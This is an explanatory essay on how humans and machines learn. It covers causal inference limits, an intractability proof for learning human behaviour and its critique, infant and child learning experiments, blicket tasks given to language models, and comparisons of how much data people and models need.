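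$$P(Y=1 \mid X=1) = 1 \quad \text{but} \quad P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1)) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Watching for another thousand years wouldn't help, since both models predict the same observations forever.

*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) proves that observations never determine the results of all interventions unless the learner makes assumptions about causes. The causal hierarchy theorem, which Elias Bareinboim and colleagues published in 2022, also covers counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened under different conditions. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarises the theorem as showing that, for almost all causal models, observational data leave questions about both interventions and counterfactuals open.

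Even experiments can fail to answer questions at the third level. Suppose that half of all patients recover if they take a drug and half recover if they don't. The drug may do nothing, or there may be two equally common kinds of patient, one that recovers only with the drug and one only without it. A trial would give the same figures in both cases. But if a patient died without the drug, taking it would have made no difference in the first case and would have saved her in the second.

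A critic of data-driven AI can turn the theorem into an argument. Intelligent action requires knowing what one's actions will cause. A machine trained on a fixed collection of data has only observations, which don't determine what its actions will cause. It will therefore choose badly whenever the right action depends on which of two models is true and both predict the same observations.

The argument's weak premise is that machines can only observe, because a learner that can act can flip the switch itself. If the hidden timer controls the lamp, the lamp and switch will differ about half the time, so the chance that they match ten times in a row is $(1/2)^{10}$, or about one in a thousand. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* pairs the level of doing with multi-armed bandits, a type of machine learning in which a program repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results. A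 language model that runs code it has written also gets information about what its actions cause.

Text also contains the results of other people's actions. If someone has written "I turned the switch on and the lamp stayed dark", the two causal models no longer predict the same text, and a reader can tell which is false without doing the experiment. A model trained on text still has to distinguish reports of experiments from reports of coincidences, and it can learn only from experiments that somebody has carried out and described. To answer a new causal question, it has to run an experiment or rely on assumptions from elsewhere.

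The theorem applies equally to people, because it concerns what data can determine, regardless of who has the data. It implies a limit for passive learners that make no causal assumptions, but not for machines in general. It does rule out one simple version of the pattern-extraction view, in which a learner can learn anything from enough passive observation, and it fits the finding that kittens needed to move for themselves to learn to use their eyes. Whether human scientists form theories in a way that goes beyond this is a separate question, which depends on cases of discovery.

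### A proof that learning is intractable

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that a machine would need too long to learn human-like intelligence from data, even if it had all the right data. The paper accepts that human thinking is computation and disputes only the claim that scaling will produce human-like intelligence.

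The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has every advantage. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of situations paired with the behaviour that people show in them. The examples contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program $A$, no longer than some limit $K$, that picks human behaviour somewhat more often than chance:

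$$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_n}\big[A(s) \in B_s\big] \;\geq\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n).$$

Here $s$ is a situation described in at most $n$ symbols, $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours and $B_s$ is the set that people might show in $s$. The fraction is therefore the success rate of random guessing. The margin $\epsilon(n)$ can shrink as situations become more complicated, but no faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$. Her method may also fail most of the time, as long as its chance of success shrinks no faster than that.

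Van Rooij and her colleagues concluded that the task is NP-hard. No one has found a method that solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The time that known methods take can grow exponentially. If it doubled with each extra symbol, a situation described in 300 symbols would need more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe.

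The argument for this conclusion connects Ingenia's task to a problem already known to be intractable. In that problem, someone receives examples that each pair a string of bits with a single bit. They must decide whether a short, fast program predicts the single bit perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, knowing that one of these is true. If Ingenia had a fast method, they could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on new ones. A program that clearly beat chance would show that a perfect one existed, and repeated failure would suggest that none did. Ingenia's method would therefore solve the intractable problem quickly, so she can't have such a method.

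Guerzhoy objects that $\mathcal{D}$ changes meaning between the description of Ingenia's task, where it is the distribution of human behaviour, and the proof, where it can be any distribution from which a computer can draw examples in a reasonable time. The proof therefore shows that no fast method learns from every such distribution. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions are easy to compute but too hard to learn from examples, and the proof does not show that human behaviour is one of them.

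He tests the reasoning by replacing "human behaviour" with "labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that no machine can feasibly learn to label the photographs, which neural networks have done well since 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones, which only requires averaging the brightness of the pixels. Machines can learn to label photographs because photographs have structure, such as edges that form shapes, and engineers chose networks suited to it. Human behaviour also has structure. For example, a person's chess moves nearly always follow the rules.

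Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that successes on problems of limited size don't refute a theorem about how difficulty grows. They expect current progress to stall for this reason, and describe any system built in the next few decades as "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. This is the boldest prediction about performance in any of these arguments, but it depends on the theorem applying to human behaviour, and Guerzhoy objects that they haven't shown that it does. Their claim to have found a minimum difficulty fails for the same reason. They made Ingenia's task easier by giving her perfect data, but may have made it harder by requiring a method that works on every distribution.

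Guerzhoy considers whether the proof might be repaired by arguing that part of human behaviour is as hard to learn as the output of a cipher, for instance because people can carry out almost any algorithm. He doubts this, since people have little working memory and do long calculations on paper. A machine could learn these written steps one at a time if the training data included them. Without them, the task would be hard for the uninteresting reason that the machine lacked necessary information, as when guessing a message without the secret key.

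He doesn't claim to have shown that machines can learn human behaviour efficiently. Researchers may never find initial assumptions that suit the task as well as those built into image networks suit photographs, and he knows of no proof either way. To repair the proof, someone would have to describe the distribution of human behaviour precisely enough to do mathematics with it, which nobody has yet done.

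## Experiments on how infants and children learn

As Guerzhoy argued, what a machine can learn from data depends on its initial assumptions. The same is true of a child. Developmental psychologists have studied what children assume at the start and how much they can learn from experience. Some of their experiments show that infants learn patterns very quickly. Others suggest that infants begin with some knowledge of the world, or that young children work out causes by experimenting.

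### Finding words in a stream of speech

Speakers rarely pause between words, so an infant who hears fluent speech has to discover where each word begins. Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996), in *Statistical Learning by 8-Month-Old Infants*, tested whether statistics alone could be enough. They used a speech synthesiser to join four invented words (such as *bidaku*, *padoti* and *golabu*) in random order, in a monotone and without pauses. The only clue to the word boundaries was the transitional probability, which measures how often one syllable follows another:

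$$P(Y \mid X) = \frac{\text{frequency of } XY}{\text{frequency of } X}.$$

In two minutes the infants heard 180 words, about 45 repetitions of each of the four words. "Da" always followed "bi", so the probability of hearing "da" after "bi" was 1. "Ku" ended a word, and any of the other three words could come next, so "pa" followed "ku" only about 15 times in 45, a probability of 1/3. A learner who notices such drops in probability can tell where words end.

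Saffran and her colleagues then played one item at a time, repeating it for as long as the infant looked towards a flashing light. The first 24 infants listened to the words for an average of 7.97 seconds and to the same syllables in new orders for 8.85 seconds. Another 24 heard a harder contrast between words and "part-words", which joined the end of one word to the start of another, as in *kupado*. They listened to the words for an average of 6.77 seconds and to the part-words for 7.60 seconds. Infants often attend longer to what is new, so these differences suggest that they had learned the words.

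The infants had also heard the words more often than the part-words, which was a simpler explanation for the result. In *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants* (1998), the same three psychologists made some words twice as common as others, to compare the rarer words with part-words that had occurred equally often. The infants still distinguished the words from the part-words, which suggests that they were tracking the probabilities.

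Kirkham, Slemmer and Johnson (2002) found similar learning in infants of two, five and eight months who watched sequences of coloured shapes, so the ability is not specific to speech. In *Statistical learning*, Aslin (2017) counts dozens of confirmations across several senses and species, though he is one of the original experimenters. The evidence that infants can use this kind of learning to find words is weaker. When Alexis Black and Christina Bergmann pooled the infant studies in 2017, they found a small effect in close variations on the 1996 experiment and no significant effect across the wider set. Elizabeth Johnson and Michael Tyler reported in 2010 that infants failed to find the invented words when these differed in length, as real words do.

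These experiments support part of the pattern-extraction view. Infants can learn regularities from exposure alone, without rewards or corrections. Aslin and Saffran (2025) call this unsupervised learning, the machine-learning term for learning without labelled answers. But the infants needed only two minutes of speech, whereas on the pattern-extraction view human intelligence comes from large amounts of data. Monkeys and rats can also learn some regularities of this kind, so the ability can't be what sets human intelligence apart.

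In 1999, Gary Marcus and his colleagues tested whether infants could learn abstract rules as well as transitional probabilities. They played seven-month-olds two minutes of three-syllable sentences with one pattern, such as "ga ti ga" and "li na li". The infants then listened longer to "wo fe fe", which broke the pattern, than to "wo fe wo", which followed it. All the test syllables were new, so the infants could not have relied on the transitional probabilities they had heard. Marcus concluded that they had learned a rule that the first and third syllables match, whatever those syllables are. Connectionists replied that a network with earlier experience of syllables could also detect sameness. This reopened the dispute over whether children learn the past tense by rules, now with evidence from much younger children.

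### What infants expect of objects, numbers and people

The Harvard psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that infants have a few innate systems for reasoning about things such as objects, numbers and agents (beings that act for a purpose). She calls these systems core knowledge. Much of her evidence comes from experiments that measure whether infants look longer at an impossible event than at a possible one.

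Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman published a well-known example in 1985. Five-month-olds watched a screen swing back and forth through a half circle, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then stood a box in its path. The screen either stopped when it reached the hidden box or kept going through the space where the box should have been. The infants looked longer at the second, impossible event, as if they expected the box to go on existing behind the screen.

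In 1992, Karen Wynn tested infants' understanding of number. Five-month-olds saw a doll on a stage, then a screen hid it and a hand put a second doll behind the screen. When the screen dropped, the infants looked longer if there was only one doll than if there were two. Amanda Woodward tested infants' understanding of agents by showing six-month-olds a hand that repeatedly reached for one of two toys, then swapping the toys' positions. The infants looked longer when the hand reached for the other toy than when it took a new path to the original toy, which suggests that they had understood the reach as aimed at a particular toy.

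Critics object that looking time is ambiguous. An infant who hasn't fully lost interest in a display may prefer what is familiar, and in the drawbridge experiment the impossible event repeated the full swing that the infants had already watched. Susan Rivera and her colleagues found in 1999 that infants looked longer at the full swing even when nothing made it impossible, perhaps because it contained more movement. In Wynn's experiment, the incorrect result, a single doll, also matched what the infants had seen at the start.

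The larger replications have had mixed results. A 2017 meta-analysis by Joan Christodoulou and colleagues combined 26 samples, totalling 550 infants, and found a modest effect in the direction Wynn reported, about a third of a standard deviation. They thought the effect would remain positive after allowing for unpublished failures. This supports Wynn's observation more than her explanation, since an infant might notice a missing doll without doing arithmetic.

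A finding about infants' social judgement failed to replicate in a large study. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported that nearly all the infants they tested reached for a puppet that had helped another up a hill rather than one that had pushed it down. ManyBabies, an international group of laboratories that repeats infant experiments together, published its replication in 2024. Of the 567 infants aged five to ten months in the final sample, 49% chose the helper, almost exactly what chance would produce. The group used videos instead of live puppets, which may have mattered, but the original effect can't be as robust as it first seemed.

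In 2015 Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson went beyond measuring looking time by letting 11-month-olds handle toys that had appeared to do impossible things. Infants who had seen a ball appear to pass through a wall tended to bang it, while those who had seen it appear to float in mid-air tended to drop it. This is hard to explain as a preference for movement, because the infants' actions suited the particular impossible event they had seen.

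### Why early knowledge may not be innate

Even if every one of these results held, they would show only that infants have certain expectations by a certain age. A five-month-old has been awake for more than a thousand hours. Since infants can pick up the statistics of an artificial language in two minutes, they have had ample time to learn that hidden objects continue to exist. (The reverse inference fails too, because an innate ability can appear late, as puberty does.)

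Two training experiments show how quickly such learning can happen. In 2003, Scott Johnson, Dima Amso and Jonathan Slemmer tested whether infants looked ahead to where a ball would come out from behind a barrier. Six-month-olds often did, but four-month-olds mostly didn't. After two minutes of watching the ball move with no barrier in the way, four-month-olds performed like the six-month-olds. In 2005, Jessica Sommerville and her colleagues gave three-month-olds, who can barely grasp, mittens that stuck to toys. After a few minutes of picking things up, the infants responded to another person's reach as Woodward's older infants had. Infants who hadn't yet used the mittens did not.

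A nativist, who thinks the knowledge is innate, can reply that training merely triggered an expectation the infants already had. Testing newborns narrows the dispute but can't rule out learning in the womb. Experimenters can go further with animals because they can control everything the animal sees. Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara raised newly hatched chicks alone, each with one object that it followed like a mother. They reported in 2011 that when the object was hidden, the chicks searched for it behind the screen that was large enough to conceal it. This is good evidence that evolution can build in some knowledge of objects. It is weaker evidence about people, because chicks walk within hours of hatching and human infants don't.

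Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta reported in 2025 that a network trained to predict missing parts of videos could usually distinguish physically possible events from impossible ones, though nobody had built the concept of an object into it. So a learner doesn't need an innate concept of objects to learn which events are possible, although infants may have one anyway.

### The poverty of the stimulus

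The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children know more about grammar than their experience could have taught them. His standard example is the English yes-or-no question. A speaker turns "the man is tall" into "is the man tall?" by moving "is" to the front. Two rules would do this: move the first "is", or move the "is" of the main clause. They give different results for "the man who is tall is here":

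- Moving the first "is" gives "Is the man who tall is here?"
- Moving the main "is" gives "Is the man who is tall here?"

Chomsky argued that both rules fit nearly everything a child hears, and that children adopt the second even though the first looks simpler. He concluded that they never consider the first, because they are born expecting grammar to depend on phrase structure rather than word order.

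In 1987, Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama tested thirty children aged three to five by having them ask a Jabba the Hutt doll questions. The experimenter said, for example, "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy." The children made many mistakes but never the one that the first-"is" rule predicts. Ben Ambridge and his colleagues later found children making a few such mistakes with other sentences, so the evidence now supports a strong tendency to avoid the mistake.

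The premise about what children hear is also open to dispute. Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz found in 2002 that sentences which distinguish the two rules are not especially rare in written English, though it is unclear how often young children hear them. Children might not need such sentences. Florencia Reali and Morten Christiansen showed in 2005 that a program that tracked only pairs of adjacent words in speech to children chose the correct question 96 times out of 100. Xuân-Nga Kam and her colleagues then traced this success to a coincidence in English. The word "who" begins questions as well as relative clauses, which makes "who is" a common pair. The program did poorly with relative clauses that lacked this overlap.

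Language models form questions like these correctly without any built-in grammar, so the structural rule can be learned from examples. This weakens the strongest form of the argument. But the models train on far more words than any child hears, and Chomsky's claim was about the evidence available to a child. As with the past-tense network, their success also doesn't show which method children use.

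Chomsky and two co-authors also argued in the *New York Times* in 2023 that language models can learn human languages and humanly impossible ones with equal ease, and so can't explain why human languages have the form they do. Julie Kallini and her colleagues tested this in 2024 by training small models on English and on distorted versions of it. In one version, a verb's ending came exactly four words after the verb. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the distorted versions, so they have a bias towards human-like languages, though nobody deliberately built it in. It is not known whether this is the same bias that children have.

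### Blickets and play

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, studies how children learn about causes. In 2000, she and David Sobel introduced the blicket detector, a box that lights up and plays music when someone puts certain blocks, called blickets, on it. Children can't have learned from anyone how the box works, so the experimenters control all the relevant evidence.

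In an experiment that Gopnik, Sobel and others published in 2001, three- and four-year-olds saw one of two demonstrations:

| | Block A | Block B | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-cause demonstration | on | off | on, on |
| Two-cause demonstration | on, on, on | off, on, on | not shown |

In both demonstrations, the box lit up on two of the three occasions when block B was on it. A child who simply counted how often the box lit up with B on it would judge B the same way both times. But most children called B a blicket only after the second demonstration. After the first, they seemed to reason that A could account for the light. This result refutes simple counting but not statistical learning in general, since a learner could track how often the box lights up when B is on it without A.

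A later study with Joshua Tenenbaum showed that children also use background knowledge. Four-year-olds saw blocks A and B turn the box on together, then saw A do it alone, which doesn't settle whether B was also a blicket, a block that turns the box on. The children tended to say it was if earlier demonstrations had shown that most blocks were blickets, and that it wasn't if blickets had been rare. A Bayesian model predicts this pattern, and the children had learned the prior in a few minutes.

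Children can also learn what kind of rule governs the box. In 2014, Christopher Lucas, Gopnik and colleagues showed four- and five-year-olds a box that needed two blickets at once to turn on. The children then saw new blocks: D did nothing on three tries, E did nothing, and D and F together turned the box on. If one blicket is enough, only F can be a blicket, but if the box needs two, D must be one as well. The children tended to say that D was a blicket too, whereas adults who had seen the same evidence mostly chose only F. Adults have more experience with devices that respond to a single cause, which seems to have made them less likely to infer that this box needed two.

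Children can get evidence about how things work by playing. Laura Schulz and Elizabeth Bonawitz gave preschoolers a box with two levers and two toys that popped up. When the experimenter had pressed both levers together, so that it was unclear which lever did what, the children kept playing with the box even though a new one was available. If they had seen each lever work separately, they preferred the new box. Bonawitz and colleagues later found that teaching can reduce this exploration. When an adult had shown preschoolers one thing a toy could do, they tried fewer other things with it and discovered fewer of its hidden functions.

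In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022) let 85 children aged four and five explore a virtual blicket detector with three objects. The children made it light up in under 30 seconds on average, then kept exploring for several minutes. They partly succeeded in identifying the blickets. They also often repeated combinations or changed the order of the objects, which a learner who wanted only to decide between the experimenters' hypotheses would not have done. The children may have been considering other possibilities, such as that order mattered, or they may just have been enjoying the lights.

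Gopnik's experiments do not fit the pattern-extraction view well, insofar as the children learn from very few trials and choose some of those trials themselves. But as in the number game, the children may have acquired their priors from earlier experience, and no blicket experiment can rule this out.

### Children and language models on the same tasks

Early language models did badly on blicket tasks. Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026), in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, recount that in 2022 GPT-3 and Google's PaLM could not infer the causal structure from descriptions of the evidence. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) tested another Google model, LaMDA, on tasks from developmental psychology and found that it did worst on causal reasoning.

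Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik added a test of tool innovation in a 2023 paper. In one problem, someone has to draw a circle without a compass and can choose a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. The ruler is associated with the compass, but the teapot can be used to draw the circle. Children aged three to seven chose correctly 85.2% of the time and adults 95.7%, compared with 75.9% for GPT-4 and 58.9% for GPT-3.5. When asked which object went best with the compass, GPT-4 did about as well as people. Yiu and her colleagues concluded that learning from text may not be enough for innovation.

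In *Reasoning about Affordances*, Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) point out that the children trailed the adults by more than GPT-4 trailed the children, yet nobody concluded that children can't innovate. They wrote 20 new problems, each with four options, and gave them to 100 British adults. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 12 to 14 percentage points below the adults when it had to answer at once. When instructed to evaluate each object first, it scored 85%, less than one point below the adults. The original gap therefore seems specific to the models of 2023 and how researchers prompted them.

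The children and models in the multiple-choice tests also had only to choose a tool from a list, which is much easier than inventing one. Sarah Beck and colleagues found in 2011 that children aged four to seven readily chose a hook to lift a bucket out of a tube, but that three- to five-year-olds given a straight pipe cleaner consistently failed to bend it into a hook. *Lomekwi* (2026), a study of whether language models discover tools, notes that children can use a demonstrated tool years before they can invent an equivalent.

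The blicket results have changed more. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that models shared the adult preference for single causes and often missed rules that need two. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) then let 102 adults and six models run their own tests on four objects, two of which were "nexioms", a new word for blickets. To succeed, they had to name both the nexioms and the rule.

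| | Machine needs both | Either one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek-chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

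Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models fell short of the top human performers on the harder rule. But they selected those performers, six for each rule, because their answers were perfect, so no model could have beaten them on accuracy. GPT-5 did better than the average adult, and when it succeeded on the harder rule it needed slightly fewer tests (10.4 against 11.2). The margin is uncertain because GPT-5's 24 trials covered only six puzzles, each repeated four times.

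The human participants also did better when they chose their own tests and saw the results. On the harder rule, 69% of the adults who ran their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched someone else's tests. In a third group, people proposed tests but saw the results of another person's, and only 12% succeeded. Planning a test apparently doesn't help unless the planner sees its result.

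Alderete and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Amigo AI, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a similar task. It scored 100% on both standard rules, though the instructions had named them as the two possibilities. In a harder version, the rule changed without warning partway through. When the new rule was simple and the model had seen the box respond under it, the model was right in 79 of 81 cases without the extra software the company was evaluating. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's opening claim that existing systems can't revise their hypotheses when the evidence warrants it. Accuracy fell to 80% when the new rule required three objects together.

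Models still vary in how well they look for evidence against their own guesses. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) found that models less prone to confirmation bias did better on a blicket task, and that telling models to think in opposites helped those that reason at length before answering.

No child took part in the studies of 2025 and 2026, so any comparison with children must rely on older experiments with different procedures. All the models in the table, and Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025 or earlier. Unlike a four-year-old, a model may also have been trained on the blicket literature, which is widely available online, and renaming the blocks doesn't hide the form of the puzzle.

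### Gopnik's position in 2026

In *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, Gopnik (2026) still defends the claim in her title, using three stories, about a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital child. In the folk tale of stone soup, travellers claim to make soup from a stone while the villagers supply all the ingredients. Gopnik compares the algorithm to the stone, because people supply the text, the ratings and the questions. In an earlier essay, which Willison (2025) quotes, she rejected the idea that language models are individual agents like people. She called them "cultural technologies", like writing, print and libraries, which give people access to what others have found out.

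Gopnik's view differs from both the pattern-extraction view and Spelke's. She considers nature versus nurture the wrong framework, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (2025). UCTV's *Three Ages, Three Ways of Thinking* summarises a talk in which she also denies that there is a single all-purpose intelligence. She distinguishes imitation, at which she thinks models excel, from finding out new things about the world. If she is right, a forecast that extends one trend line towards "general intelligence" may reflect progress in only some of the abilities the term covers.

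GPT-5's results count against the simplest version of her claim, that language models can't discover an unfamiliar causal structure by experiment. They don't count much against a more careful version, because in all these tests the experimenter supplied the objects, the possible actions and the question. Kosoy's four-year-olds kept experimenting for minutes after they had made the machine work. To test whether a model does the same, researchers would have to leave it in an unfamiliar environment without a question and see what it investigates.

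## How much data people and machines need

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A four-year-old who works out how a blicket machine operates has heard perhaps 40 million words, while language models that solve such puzzles have usually trained on trillions. The comparison matters for the pattern-extraction view because, if people learn more from less data, their advantage is in how they use data or in what they had before receiving any.

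### Counting words

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, that comes to

$$2{,}000 \times 16 \times 365 \times 18 \approx 2.1 \times 10^{8} \text{ words},$$

or roughly 200 million tokens if each word counts as one. Patel puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and calls the difference close to a millionfold. That is the top of his range, since 10 trillion tokens would be only 50,000 times the human figure. Some developers publish their totals. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion tokens and Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion, which gives ratios of 75,000 and 200,000.

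The human figure is also uncertain, though much less so. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites an estimate of about 50 million words by the age of five, which is close to Patel's rate. Recordings of young children suggest that they hear only a few million adult words a year. The gap between people and machines is too large for any plausible correction to close.

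However, the ratio compares learners with different levels of skill. A leading model's training text covers case law, organic chemistry and dozens of programming languages, and no person knows all of that. Some of the trillions of tokens provide this breadth, so the ratio overstates how much more data a model needs than a person to learn any one thing.

### Counting what the senses take in

Children also see, hear and touch things. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2024 that counting what they see reverses the comparison. He estimated that a child's 2 million optic nerve fibres each carry 10 bytes a second, and concluded that over 16,000 waking hours a four-year-old has taken in more than 50 times as much data as a large language model.

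A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, which argues that most of the gap dissolves on inspection, corrects his figures. Measurements in guinea pigs suggest about 10 bits a second per fibre, an eighth of LeCun's number. The two eyes also see mostly the same things, so the essay counts them as 1.2 eyes. By the age of 12, the total is

$$10^{6} \times 10 \text{ bits/s} \times 1.2 \times (2 \times 10^{8} \text{ s}) = 2.4 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits}.$$

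Forty trillion tokens of text contain about $1.6 \times 10^{14}$ bits, at four bits per token. On this count, the child has received about 15 times as much information as the model.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern considers such totals meaningless, because most of what reaches the eye is predictable from what came just before. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2026), he writes that measurements of an image's content usually come to the equivalent of a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. If a child takes in one new image a second, at 300 to 1,000 tokens each, the total by age 12 is 60 to 200 billion tokens. This agrees with Patel's estimate of tens to hundreds of billions by adulthood and is still far below the trillions in a text corpus. The essay's bits, converted at four to a token, would come to 600 trillion tokens, at least 3,000 times as many. Counting therefore cannot show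 whether sensory input makes up the difference in data between people and machines.

People who lack a sense provide better evidence. Patel argues that blind and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else, so sensory data can't be what makes people smart. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who replied to the LessWrong essay, estimates that over 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual. Yet people blind from birth don't have the enormous disadvantage we would expect if that data were essential.

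This is a strong argument against the importance of large amounts of visual data. It doesn't show that a mind could develop from words alone, because blind children still handle objects, move around and find out what their actions do. The evidence from deafness is less clear. Patel thinks deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million tokens, but he cites no study. Ursula Bellugi and Susan Fischer found in 1972 that signers convey propositions at about the same rate as speakers. Gwern makes the more cautious claim that deaf and blind people often do much worse on language tests but reason normally about unfamiliar problems.

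### Models trained on a child's share of words

Researchers can also give a machine only as much language as a child gets. In the BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, teams compete to train the best language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports 32 models from that year's competition.

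The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The best results that Bazin and colleagues found were 81% after 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score a little under 90%, and the majority answer of several people scores 96%.

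That is impressive for so little text, but the models had some help. The team behind both top scores took a third of its training text from Cosmopedia, which another language model wrote after training on far more data. BabyLM models also train on the same text repeatedly. The 2025 rules allowed ten passes over the full 100 million words, or a billion words in total. The organisers had earlier defended repetition by arguing that people revisit their memories, but Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers gave no evidence that children learn grammar this way.

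Language models score lower on the constructions that linguists use to argue for innate grammar. A GPT-2-style model trained on 10 million words got 65% on a test of these constructions. It hardly did better than chance at forming questions, the skill that Crain and Nakayama tested in children, and training on 50 million words didn't help. Children have mostly adult-like syntax by five, after hearing about that many words. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the BabyLM results don't refute Chomsky's argument, though they don't confirm it either, because a different general-purpose learner might succeed.

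Small models lag further behind in knowledge of the world than in grammar. The 2026 competition kept the same word limits (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the highest score in the 100-million-word track on a test of everyday knowledge was 59.5%, where guessing would score about 50%. Charpentier and colleagues found a similar split in 2025. Some of the small models matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the grammar test BLiMP, but none came close to it or to people on a set of tests that includes reading comprehension and inference. Much of grammar can therefore be learned from a child's share of words, and the trillions of tokens used to train large models seem to contribute mainly knowledge and reasoning.

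Many teams in the competition ordered their texts from simple to complex, as a parent might, but new network designs and training objectives improved sample efficiency more. Larger networks did not reliably do better. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) describes a model with 12 million parameters that scored 71% on BLiMP after training on 10 million words, compared with 65% for a GPT-2 model ten times its size. The smaller model passes its input through the same layers several times, which takes more computation but no more data.

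These models may learn differently from children. Bazin and colleagues found no consistent benefit from training them on speech addressed to children instead of Wikipedia. They infer that children either start with different biases or use information in speech that transcripts omit, such as who is talking. BLiMP may also be too coarse to detect a benefit.

### Models trained on one child's video

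A transcript leaves out what the child was looking at. Several groups have therefore used SAYCam, about 500 hours of video from cameras that three children wore on their heads between the ages of 6 and 32 months. The children wore the cameras for an hour or two a week (*Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, 2020), so the recordings cover only a small part of their experience.

Wai Keen Vong and colleagues published the best-known study in 2024, in *Science*. They took 61 hours of video from one child, about 1% of his waking life over that period, and paired some 600,000 frames with 37,500 utterances that people had transcribed. Their network converts each frame and each utterance into a list of numbers. Training makes the lists similar when the frame and utterance occurred together and dissimilar when they didn't. The researchers tested the network by giving it a word such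 as "ball" and four frames, one of which showed the object. It chose the right frame 62% of the time, against 25% for guessing. On pictures of objects against a plain background, which looked quite unlike the child's home, its accuracy fell to 35%.

The study shows that a learner can connect some nouns to objects using a small fraction of one child's experience, without built-in knowledge of what words are for, but not that children learn this way. Jeffrey Bowers objected in 2025 that the training was too unlike a child's to support such conclusions. For example, the network was trained on the same frames many times in shuffled order, whereas a child experiences each event once.

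Later work has answered part of this criticism. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025), by Vong and Brenden Lake, used automatic transcription to get about seven times as much training data and repeated the study with all three children. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) describes a network that learned words from a single pass through the video in its original order. *Objects Before Words* (2026), by Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues, gave a network a bias towards objects by using software to outline candidate objects and track them from frame to frame. Spelke considers this bias fundamental, but adding it produced a modest gain in accuracy of 2.6 percentage points over Vong's model.

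Other skills may also need little data. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) reports that a network trained to predict one child's video could estimate depth and motion and tell which parts of a scene belong to one object, with no further training. However, infants and toddlers already have these abilities. None of the models trained on one child's data can hold a conversation, so they don't explain the difference between a toddler's abilities and an adult's.

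### Evolution as earlier training

People may need little data because evolution had already done most of the training. Patel argues that the genome is too small to hold the results. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, but the actual figure is lower. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each carries two bits because it is one of four kinds, so the total is about 750 megabytes. A model with 5 trillion parameters, his guess for a leading one, takes up 5 terabytes at one byte per parameter, nearly 7,000 times the size of the genome.

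This rules out the idea that people inherit anything like a trained network, with each connection already set. It doesn't rule out inherited priors, because a short set of instructions can still steer what a brain learns, as Patel accepts. The LessWrong essay describes a 2026 experiment in which Lee and colleagues first trained a language model on patterns that simple random rules had generated on a grid. After about 160 million tokens of these patterns, the model learned ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. The patterns helped more than web text did, even when the model was given ten times as much web text. A very short program can generate such patterns, so useful priors can be specified with little information. The gain was tiny compared with a 75,000-fold gap, though evolution had far longer to search for better priors.

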